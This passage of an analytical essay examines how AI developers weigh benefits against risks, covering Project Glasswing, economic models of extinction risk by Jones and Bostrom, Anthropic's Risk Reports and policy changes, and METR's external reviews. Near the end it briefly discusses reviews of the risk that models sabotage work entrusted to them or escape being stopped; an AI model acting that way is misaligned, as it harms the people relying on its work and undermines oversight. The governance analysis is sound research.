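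VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been overstated. This is weak evidence either way, because attackers would use almost none of the flaws Glasswing found both if it were working perfectly and if the flaws were harmless. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that went unfixed for longer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

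Glasswing still leaves a better record than most claims of benefit do. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a code computed from the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so Anthropic can't rewrite an entry after seeing the outcome.

### Scientific progress

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues combined their survey with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and data on more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Scientists put most of the time they saved back into research. But as AI made some stages easier, the delays moved to physical experiments and checking. Scientists reported that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, spent a lot of time verifying AI output, and were favouring safer questions.

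The hours an AI model saves scientists can overstate how much it speeds up discovery. If a project needs 10 weeks of analysis and 40 weeks in the laboratory, a model that halves the analysis time shortens the project from 50 weeks to 45, so the discovery arrives only 10% sooner.

The survey has a conflict of interest because 15 of the study's 18 authors list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind. Rival companies have published similar research on their own products. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT, and 98% of the 250 respondents to its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that this is a forecast. Respondents imagined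 a discovery that would take 10 years without AI and guessed how much sooner it would come with AI.

Specific breakthroughs are easier to credit. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has clearly advanced biology. But it is a specialised model, and Codreanu and colleagues found little overlap between the tasks scientists give to such models and those they give to general ones. A developer therefore can't count AlphaFold's benefits in favour of releasing a general chatbot.

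A company could learn more by giving early access to some laboratories, chosen by lottery, and using the rest as a control group. It could then compare how long each group took to get from a hypothesis to a confirmed result. The comparison might come too late for the first release decision, but it would improve the next one.

### Influence at the frontier

Some developers argue that a company that takes safety seriously must build leading models to influence how the industry and governments handle them. Anthropic counts this influence among the benefits of its work. An outsider could check for it by looking for safeguards that rivals copied or laws based on a company's practices. Glasswing may be an example of this influence, since Anthropic reports that it spurred many other organisations to scan their code with publicly available models.

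But nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had fallen behind. Its presence may also push rivals to move faster, which would be a harm. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more influence on the race to superintelligence than almost anyone. Häggström regards that influence as a threat to his own chances of living to 65.

A developer's influence over its industry is also a suspiciously convenient benefit to claim, because almost any commercially successful release adds to it. The developer could make the claim checkable by naming a practice it expects rivals to adopt because of its position, and a date by which they should have adopted it. It should also avoid listing both its influence and the safer industry that might result as benefits. The influence is valuable because of that result, so counting both inflates the total.

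### Compared with what?

When a company holds back a model, the model's benefits usually arrive later, from that company or another. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On that forecast, the benefit of giving defenders early access was a head start of at most a year.

Once the most important defenders have restricted access to a model, the case for releasing it to everyone rests on the additional benefit to those who still lack it. That benefit could be large, since Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need such tools, but it doesn't include fixes that the first 200 organisations have already made.

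A new model adds less benefit and less risk when similar models are already available. A developer can mislead itself or others by subtracting what already exists from only the benefits or only the risks. Suppose that a new model would produce $12 billion a year in benefits and $18 billion in expected harm, but that a rival's public model already accounts for 90% of both. The new model then adds $1.2 billion in benefits and $1.8 billion in expected harm, but a developer that made the subtraction only for harm would compare $12 billion in benefits with $1.8 billion in harm and wrongly conclude that the benefits are larger.

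| What the developer counts | Benefits | Expected harm | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute benefits and absolute risks | $12 billion | $18 billion | –$6 billion |
| Marginal benefits and marginal risks | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Absolute benefits and marginal risks | $12 billion | $1.8 billion | +$10.2 billion |

The release does more harm than good if its benefits and risks are measured against the same baseline, whichever baseline that is, but it looks excellent if the baselines are mixed. Google's framework allows this mistake because it uses marginal risk for misuse but gives no baseline for the benefits of open release.

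A rival's existing model doesn't always reduce a new model's added benefit and added risk by the same proportion. If the rival's model is nearly as useful but reliably refuses dangerous requests, a new model without safeguards adds little benefit, but almost all of its risk is new. A developer therefore has to estimate the two reductions separately.

### A bet on living standards

Economists have also asked how much risk enormous benefits could justify in principle. In the best-known attempt, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones of Stanford University weighs much faster economic growth against a chance of human extinction (Jones, 2023).

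In a simplified, one-step version, humanity can either refuse AI and stay as it is or accept it. If it accepts, there is a probability *p* that everyone dies. Otherwise, everyone can consume ten times as much from then on.

1. Count death as zero and call today's consumption 1.
2. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000.
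3. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Wellbeing is then 6 + ln(consumption), which is 6 today and 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3, after a tenfold rise.
4. The bet is worth taking if (1 – *p*) × 8.3 is greater than 6. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore ln 10 / (6 + ln 10), or about 28%.

Many economists think the value of extra consumption falls faster than this. Risk aversion is a measure of how fast it falls, and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. With risk aversion of 2 and the same starting point, wellbeing is 7 – 1/consumption. It rises only from 6 to 6.9, so the highest acceptable risk drops to 0.9/6.9, or about 13%. Even infinite consumption couldn't raise wellbeing above 7, so it would justify a risk of only about 14%.

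These percentages are an illustration and don't appear in Jones's paper. His fuller model includes economic growth of 2% a year without AI, a normal death rate and some discounting of the future. It gives these limits on a one-time risk of extinction:

| If AI succeeds | Nearly logarithmic | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
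| Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

If risk aversion is 2 or 3, halving death rates justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Each extra dollar matters less as people get richer, whereas the benefit of longer lives is measured in the same unit as the danger, years of life. A developer therefore has a much better argument for taking a serious risk to life if its model will save lives than if it will make people richer.

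The 4.9% limit also depends on how much the economy would grow without AI. If it didn't grow at all, the limit would be about 12%, because there would be no ordinary growth to subtract from AI's benefits.

A delay has a larger effect. Suppose people who refuse the one-step bet get the same tenfold rise a year later, with no risk of extinction. With Jones's discount rate of 2% a year for impatience and ordinary deaths, the highest acceptable risk falls from 28% to about 0.55% under logarithmic utility, and from 13% to about 0.26% with risk aversion of 2. It falls this far because going ahead now puts people's whole future at risk for only one extra year of greater wealth.

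### Bostrom's argument for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on longer lives and reaches far more permissive conclusions. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

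His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it would raise life expectancy when (1 – *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, *p* would have to be below about 33%.

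Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk when waiting could reduce it. In his more detailed models, the best delay depends on the initial risk and on how quickly safety improves, and is often no more than a few years. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because a short wait is enough. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it while researchers test it. He adds that tests are valuable only if decision makers let the results change what they do.

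The case for waiting depends partly on the assumed rate of ordinary deaths. Bostrom's basic model gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. On that assumption, if the risk of catastrophe were 20% today, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk below about 18%. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, a third of the rate he assumes. At the lower rate, the same delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to just below 19.4%.

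Häggström described the paper as arguing mostly for rushing ahead, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom is more careful than that suggests. He writes that his analysis doesn't imply particular policies, and his preface to an online version advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### Who gains, who is at risk, and who is left out

In both models, everyone shares the gains and the danger equally. But a developer's shareholders and customers tend to benefit first, while a pandemic could kill people who have never used AI. If only half of humanity received the tenfold rise in Jones's one-step bet, the highest risk acceptable on average would fall from 28% to 16%. For the half that received nothing, it would be zero, because they would risk their lives without any gain.

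Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait, while young and comfortable people would do better with a later, safer one. A policy that prioritised the worst off could therefore favour an earlier launch, provided the benefits reached them.

Jones's numbers are also hard to apply outside rich countries. In the version with risk aversion of 2, wellbeing falls below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means their lives aren't worth living, which is absurd. Jones fitted the formula to the average American, so a company shouldn't use it to decide what risks everyone else should accept.

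An even bigger omission is future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately sets aside. If they count, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive, and a delay that makes extinction less likely could be worth a great deal. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be right on this view. His defenders can reply that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to foreigners alive today.

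Jones includes future people in his model, but they don't always make it more cautious. With risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the risk that is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

Other assumptions can reverse the answer. In Jones's simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a constant annual risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the best choice is never to start. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up", and nobody can currently measure a difference that small.

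### Why publish the estimates anyway?

These objections are good reasons not to decide by formula, but they don't remove the need to weigh benefits. Like a numerical risk tolerance, a published estimate of benefits reveals the assumptions behind a decision and sometimes lets other people catch a mistake.

Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) to study when society should pause AI. In August 2025 he announced that a coding error had affected the results, and that the corrected version favoured pauses in some cases where the original had not. An error in an unpublished calculation could support a wrong decision for years without anyone noticing.

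Glasswing offers a similar argument for publishing measured benefits. Because Anthropic released its totals and definitions, critics could argue about whether to count 217 fixes or 629, and how many reports wasted maintainers' time. In May, Anthropic wrote that it expected many more patches soon, but it could have gone further by forecasting a number. Readers could then have judged whether 629 was a clear disappointment, as it would have been against a forecast of 2,000 by November, or a success, as it would have been against a forecast of 300.

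Publishing also carries a risk, because a company could choose assumptions that favour release and present the result as science. Reporting the answer under several assumptions would make this harder. For example, a developer that cited the 28% from the one-step bet should also have to publish the 0.55% that applies if the same benefits would arrive safely a year later.

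## What does a published risk-benefit rationale contain?

Google and Meta let benefits count without promising to explain how, and OpenAI leaves them out of its written criteria. Anthropic promises a published conclusion on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has issued two, in February and August 2026, and both times it found that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". The reports are detailed and often candid about risk, but their discussion of benefits is mostly a list of good things the company has done, which makes the conclusion hard to check.

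### Two levels of justification

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain "whether, and if so why" the company believes that benefits justify the identified risks. The policy doesn't specify which benefits count or how good the evidence for them has to be. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

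The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the company's directors.

Anthropic must provide a fuller analysis when it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead "based partly on" marginal risk. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also analyse the benefits, "if any", of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier. This makes sense, because a company that goes ahead despite a high overall risk, on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, should show the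 benefits of doing so.

The board and the trust have to approve a report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision. If it plays a minor role, Anthropic still has to give readers the benefits analysis but doesn't need approval from the board or the trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve the report, also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so can help decide whether the board and the trust have to approve it too.

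If Anthropic found the industry-wide risk high and went ahead purely because it expected its models to cure diseases, it would not be relying on marginal risk. Neither the fuller analysis nor the extra approval would then apply, even though the decision would rest entirely on benefits.

Anthropic rated every risk low in both reports, so the fuller level has apparently never come into play.

### The February list of benefits

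In February, Anthropic devoted about four pages to the benefits of being a frontier company, meaning one whose models are among the world's most capable. It described three ways that position lets it do good.

Anthropic can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as life sciences and education. It can also make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt. The argument is that only a company competing at the frontier learns what a safeguard costs. Once it has brought the cost down, rivals may copy the safeguard and lawmakers may consider it practical enough to require. Finally, Anthropic can tell the public what its models can do, and it thinks it is more credible because it builds them. This benefit doesn't depend on rivals following its example.

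The examples include research methods that Anthropic describes as widely used, published defences against misuse and theft, and support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Almost the only figures are a 70–75% discount for nonprofits and a count of more than 10,000 scientists who had used Anthropic's connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. These figures measure activity. They don't show what nonprofits achieved with their subscriptions or whether any scientist discovered anything sooner.

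Anthropic chooses a sensible baseline. It says it is counting only its "differential impacts, beyond those of the industry as a whole". But it doesn't subtract the benefits that other companies would have provided anyway, which would mean estimating, for instance, how many of the 10,000 scientists would otherwise have used a rival's tools.

The risk-benefit determination is two sentences long. In the first, Anthropic repeats that the risks are low, with one caveat. In the second, it concludes that its work to date passes the test because that work leaves the company well placed to do various things that might be beneficial. That sentence begins with a "while" clause but has no main clause. The slip is trivial (the executive summary has a complete version), but it suggests that nobody treated this as the sentence the report depended on.

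Anthropic says the benefits section is short because low risks don't need much to outweigh them, and expects it to become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. A short analysis is reasonable for a harmless product, but "low" can describe a wide range of risks. In August, Anthropic used the word for a weapons risk that it estimated at up to 1 in 50 per decade.

### The cost of being at the frontier

The caveat is that by building powerful models, Anthropic may help other developers build them sooner. Rivals can train on its models' outputs (a practice called distillation) or work out its methods, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field.

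Anthropic says faster AI progress could be bad because it leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to regulate. It could also be good because it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and because highly advanced AI may then arrive while computing hardware is still fairly scarce, which would limit how suddenly things could change. Anthropic concludes that it "isn't obvious" whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall, or whether it does more good than harm.

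This answer is honest, but it omits acceleration, one of the largest terms in the total. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that Anthropic's position at the frontier produces 10 units of benefit and its models directly cause 1 unit of expected harm. If the effect of acceleration could be anywhere from 30 units of harm to 30 units of benefit, the total is between –21 and +39. Better evidence that the direct harm is small would barely narrow that range. Anthropic also cannot treat acceleration as a separate issue, because it comes from the same frontier position that produces the benefits. With these numbers, Anthropic could claim at most that its work passes the test unless acceleration causes more than 9 units of harm.

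### One verdict for a whole company

Both determinations cover Anthropic's work as a whole, so the benefits of good models can easily mask the harm from a bad one. Suppose a company's existing models bring $10 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm a year, and a new model would add $1 billion in benefits and $3 billion in harm. The company would still pass, with $11 billion in benefits against $5 billion in harm, although releasing the new model would make the world $2 billion worse off. Drug regulators don't allow this. Biogen's successful multiple sclerosis drugs didn't count in favour of aducanumab.

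Under version 3.4, Anthropic is supposed to assess each model a report covers and to justify grouping similar ones together. It could argue that influence and credibility belong to the company, so dividing them among models would be arbitrary. But it could still ask how much influence it would lose by releasing a particular model six months later, or only to selected customers, which is a much easier question to answer than whether the company should exist.

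Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he doesn't apply it to the Risk Reports. He recalls people asking whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if the chance of disaster were fixed. He thought this was the wrong way to look at it because developers can change the size of the risk, so they should also ask how to build AI. A verdict on the whole company can't show whether a particular safeguard was worth adding, so it is little help in deciding how to build AI.

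The February report contains one weighing on this smaller scale. Because wider biological filters would hinder life-science research, Anthropic wasn't sure that any way of reducing the risk of new weapons to a very low level would pass a cost-benefit test. This is the most informative benefit argument in the document, because it identifies a specific benefit, the safeguard that would reduce it and the risk that would remain without that safeguard. Readers could also check later what Anthropic decided. Mowshowitz describes the filters on a later model, Claude Mythos 5, as "draconian classifiers on everything biological", so Anthropic seems to have accepted a good deal of lost research for the sake of safety on that model.

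### Higher risk ratings, same conclusion

By August, most of Anthropic's ratings had risen. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gives the new ratings.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
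| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Societal cost-benefit test | Passed | Passed |

The conclusion can stay the same even though three ratings rose, because the benefits may already have outweighed the risks by a wide margin, or may have grown too. Anthropic also thought its arguments on misalignment would "likely still support" the old rating, but raised that rating because of uncertainty. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed about the change.

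But a reader can't tell which of these explanations is right, because Anthropic never said how large the margin was. In February it expected the benefits section to matter more as risks rose, but judging by Mowshowitz's summary, it mainly lengthened the list of benefits. The August list includes Project Glasswing, the delayed release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, its support for state safety laws, and its work on its models' character and welfare. Mowshowitz responds to the conclusion with "They would think that." He sees some merit in several of the claims, but less than he had hoped for from Anthropic.

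Anthropic also changed one of its thresholds between the two reports. In February, a model would have crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team. Since May, it has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic thought its models might give significant help but didn't meet the new definition, so they might have crossed the old threshold. The new wording may well describe the real obstacle to a weapons programme better, and Mowshowitz finds it reasonable as a main scenario, though he worries about ignoring other routes. But the risk-benefit conclusion is harder to check because the definition of danger changed while the models were improving.

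The higher rating for misalignment didn't stop new releases either. Anthropic repeated it when it released Claude Fable 5.1.

### The reports as a drug reviewer would see them

The FDA's five rows are a useful test because they don't demand a formula.

| FDA's row | February report | August report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The condition | Implied: less careful companies may lead AI development | Implied again |
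| Other options | Other ways of doing good exist, but Anthropic doesn't describe them | Mainly an implied comparison with rivals |
| Benefit | A list of activities, with a few usage figures | A longer list that includes Project Glasswing |
| Risk and risk management | About 75 pages on four threats | Most of a 186-page report, including the company's own failures |
| Conclusion | Two sentences | Passed again, but could change as models improve |

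The risk row is very good. In August, Anthropic disclosed embarrassing mistakes, corrected its earlier rating, and published a review by its model Claude, which found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Few drug companies would disclose this much voluntarily. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports at first and now says he was wrong.

The first two rows are the weakest, and they matter most to Anthropic's argument. Its case for staying at the frontier depends on what would happen if it left. Anthropic argues in the introduction to its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. A drug reviewer would want to know which companies those are, how far behind they are and how much weaker their safeguards are. The policy requires almost exactly this comparison when Anthropic relies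 on marginal risk, but not when the ordinary benefits section relies on marginal benefit, which needs the same evidence.

The benefit row has no threshold comparable to the half-point difference that aducanumab had to achieve on its 18-point scale. No outsider has supplied one so far. METR (2026) reviewed only the February section on automated research.

### What would have reversed the conclusion?

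Anthropic's February benefits section and determination don't name any finding that would have made the company fail its test. The company writes that its frontier position isn't "something to be preserved at all costs", which concedes that some circumstances would justify giving it up, but it doesn't say which. In August, according to Benzinga, Anthropic acknowledged that the balance could shift as its systems became more capable. That acknowledgment doesn't specify the point at which the answer would change.

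The nearest thing to reversing evidence is in an appendix to the policy, which covers models able to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. Anthropic commits to delaying such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will wait until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
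- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed their overall safety.

These conditions follow from Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier, because in both situations it can no longer argue that holding back would let someone more careless take the lead. But they don't cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which at least one careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", and no level of risk obliges it to stop.

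The company could draw the missing conditions from its own account of its benefits. It hopes that rivals and lawmakers will adopt its safety practices, so it could agree to reconsider its conclusion if none had done so within two years. It also worries about distillation, so it could agree to reconsider if someone used its models' outputs to build a comparably dangerous model without safeguards. Some of this evidence might well help its case. Anthropic was the first company to adopt a safety framework, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

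The policy also requires each report to review changes in safeguards, some decisions to use new models internally and missed safety goals, but it has no provision for checking whether the benefits claimed earlier were achieved. Makers of medical devices do have to check this.

### Putting benefits inside a safety case

A developer could make benefits part of the safety case instead of adding a benefits section to the end of a risk report. In 2023, Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published a template for this, which they call an ethics assurance argument. Like a safety case, it breaks a top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The top claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. Their example is an imaginary self-driving taxi service in a city centre.

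To support the top claim, the developer argues, for each affected group, that the system benefits people and that the remaining risk of harm and any limits on their control over their own lives are tolerable. The developer must then show that these benefits, risks and limits are distributed fairly across the groups. Openness about the system supports the whole argument.

For an AI model that helps biologists, the comparison might start like this. The entries are illustrative.

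| Group | Expected benefit | Remaining risk | Say in the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists who use the model | Faster analysis | A pandemic from misuse | Can choose whether to use it |
| Patients | Possibly earlier treatments | The same pandemic | None |
| People who can't afford those treatments | Little | The same pandemic, with worse medical care | None |
| The developer | Revenue and influence | The same pandemic, plus lawsuits | Makes it |

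A company-wide total would hide the third row. Because the table lists it separately, the developer has to defend it, perhaps by paying for pandemic preparedness in poor countries or by restricting access until its safeguards improve. A critic can also dispute a single entry, such as "possibly earlier treatments", without refuting the entire document.

The template doesn't specify how much benefit makes a risk fair, so two reasonable people can fill in the same table and disagree. Structured arguments can also make people overconfident about safety. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Three years later, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that a plane with decades of service was safe.

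Including benefits may also lead reviewers who are impressed by a medical breakthrough to scrutinize the safety evidence less closely. British nuclear regulation avoids this by requiring separate judgments of benefit and safety. The York template offers some protection, since a risk is supposed to be tolerable before anyone asks whether its distribution is fair. An AI developer using the template would do well to have different people judge the two questions.

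### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies left much less room for weighing benefits. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". It had to delay any model that failed this requirement, however useful the model was. The rule resembled HSE's top zone, in which benefits almost never justify the risk.

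Version 3.0 ended that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list unilaterally because careful companies could pause while careless ones took the lead. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Changing the rule early is better than changing it when a finished model fails, but nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept its promise when doing so required a sacrifice.

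In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, defended the move away from "hard commitments", which he expected to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. By his account, the promise was never as firm as many readers believed, though he accepted that it was easy to get the wrong impression.

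This makes the change smaller, but the old rule still has some value, because a company has to revise it in public, where outsiders can ask why. Mowshowitz would like developers to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. But he argues that companies should be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones.

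Harsher criticism came in November, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement in which leading figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" to build AI that can improve itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, joined the criticism, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Anthropic and its critics agree that the company is at the frontier and that its presence there affects everyone else. Anthropic considers this mainly a benefit because it can set an example, while its critics consider it mainly a harm because it speeds up the race. Anthropic left this question open in February, when it couldn't tell whether acceleration was good or bad, so its published rationale contains little that either side can use in the argument.

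On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Defenders of the new policy can point out that the company stopped voluntarily, though critics can reply that it is equally free to resume. Amodei announced the pause in an essay, three and a half months after a Risk Report had found that the company's work passed its cost-benefit test. If the balance had changed for new releases, outsiders could not have predicted that from the test.

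## What can third-party reviewers verify?

Readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports can't check much of the evidence because the company keeps it confidential, but outside reviewers with access to internal files can check more. They can usually establish whether a developer followed its own rules, and they can find gaps in its reasoning about risk, as the non-profit METR did with Anthropic's February report. The company's weighing of benefits is harder to check because there is no agreed standard for assessing it, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic deal only with risk.

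### Procedure, risk reasoning and benefits

"External review" can refer to three quite different jobs.

| What the reviewer checks | Access needed | Expertise needed | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the company followed its procedure | Dated records, approvals, interviews | Auditing or law | A missed step or deadline |
| Whether its risk reasoning holds | The unredacted report, raw test results, the model, staff who answer questions | AI testing, plus biology or security for particular threats | A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support |
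| Whether its weighing of benefits is reasonable | All of the above, plus usage data, forecasts and the options the company rejected | Economics, plus the fields that are supposed to benefit | Nothing agreed so far |

Anthropic's check of its own compliance in 2024 shows how much the first two jobs can differ. Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. Anyone could confirm that from the dates, and the delay hardly mattered. The company also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Such an omission can make a dangerous model look safe, and only someone who understands the tests can judge how much difference it made. Anthropic concluded that all of its lapses posed minimal risk, but a reviewer who checked only procedure could not have confirmed that.

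Reviewing benefits requires reviewers with different expertise. Anyone with access to usage logs can count the scientists who used a model, but working out what they gained from it requires knowledge of their fields. A lack of expertise already limits some reviews of risk. METR, which specialises in what AI agents can do and whether anyone could stop them, didn't look deeply into one of Anthropic's claims because it lacked knowledge of fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

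### Anthropic's terms for external review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with it.

A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. GovAI calls this "a very high bar". It is also narrow, because it concerns only the automation of AI research. A model that could help a team develop a new biological weapon would not trigger a review, no matter how much of the report Anthropic redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the bar, but the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare a report significantly redacted without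 the chief executive's agreement.

Since 29 April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any report or section. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both point out that it didn't request one for the August report. That report didn't trigger the mandatory review because Anthropic had concluded that its models could not yet replace its researchers or double the pace of progress, so only the trust could have required one.

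Anthropic picks the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. They need experience testing for dangerous capabilities, and must not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. They should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic gives the example of avoiding a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with it. Under that wording, a firm that earned most of its income from AI companies might still qualify.

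Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must address:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks;
- how strong its reasoning is;
- whether they disagree with any key claims, and why;
- how Anthropic could reduce the risks further;
- whether the redactions are justified, strike a reasonable balance with the public's interest in knowing, and bear on any of the disagreements.

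The list doesn't mention the risk-benefit determination. Anthropic has to show every section of the report to at least one reviewer, so someone would receive the pages on benefits, but they could ignore the determination and still do everything the policy requires. A reviewer could also choose to criticise it as one of the report's key claims, since Anthropic restricts only the disclosure of confidential information.

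The timing also limits what a review can do, because reviewers get the report after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. A critical review could still embarrass the company or persuade it to change course. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report.

About once a year, the company also commissions a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report explains whether benefits justify the risks, and the two sentences in the February report would meet that requirement.

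Anthropic defends its modest terms by pointing out that no well-established organisations do this kind of work. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, reply that the company could help such organisations get started by committing to work with them.

### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic was not required to have its February report reviewed, but it gave METR access to evidence behind the section on automated research. The two had worked together before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and a further review published in March (METR, 2026) both addressed the risk that models might sabotage work entrusted to them.

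In February Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of the tests meant to measure this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

From 6 March, a small team at METR studied the survey questions, information about how Anthropic followed up with respondents, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for faster research. It could also use material from its earlier sabotage review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

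METR's most damaging objection is to the answers employees could choose from. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

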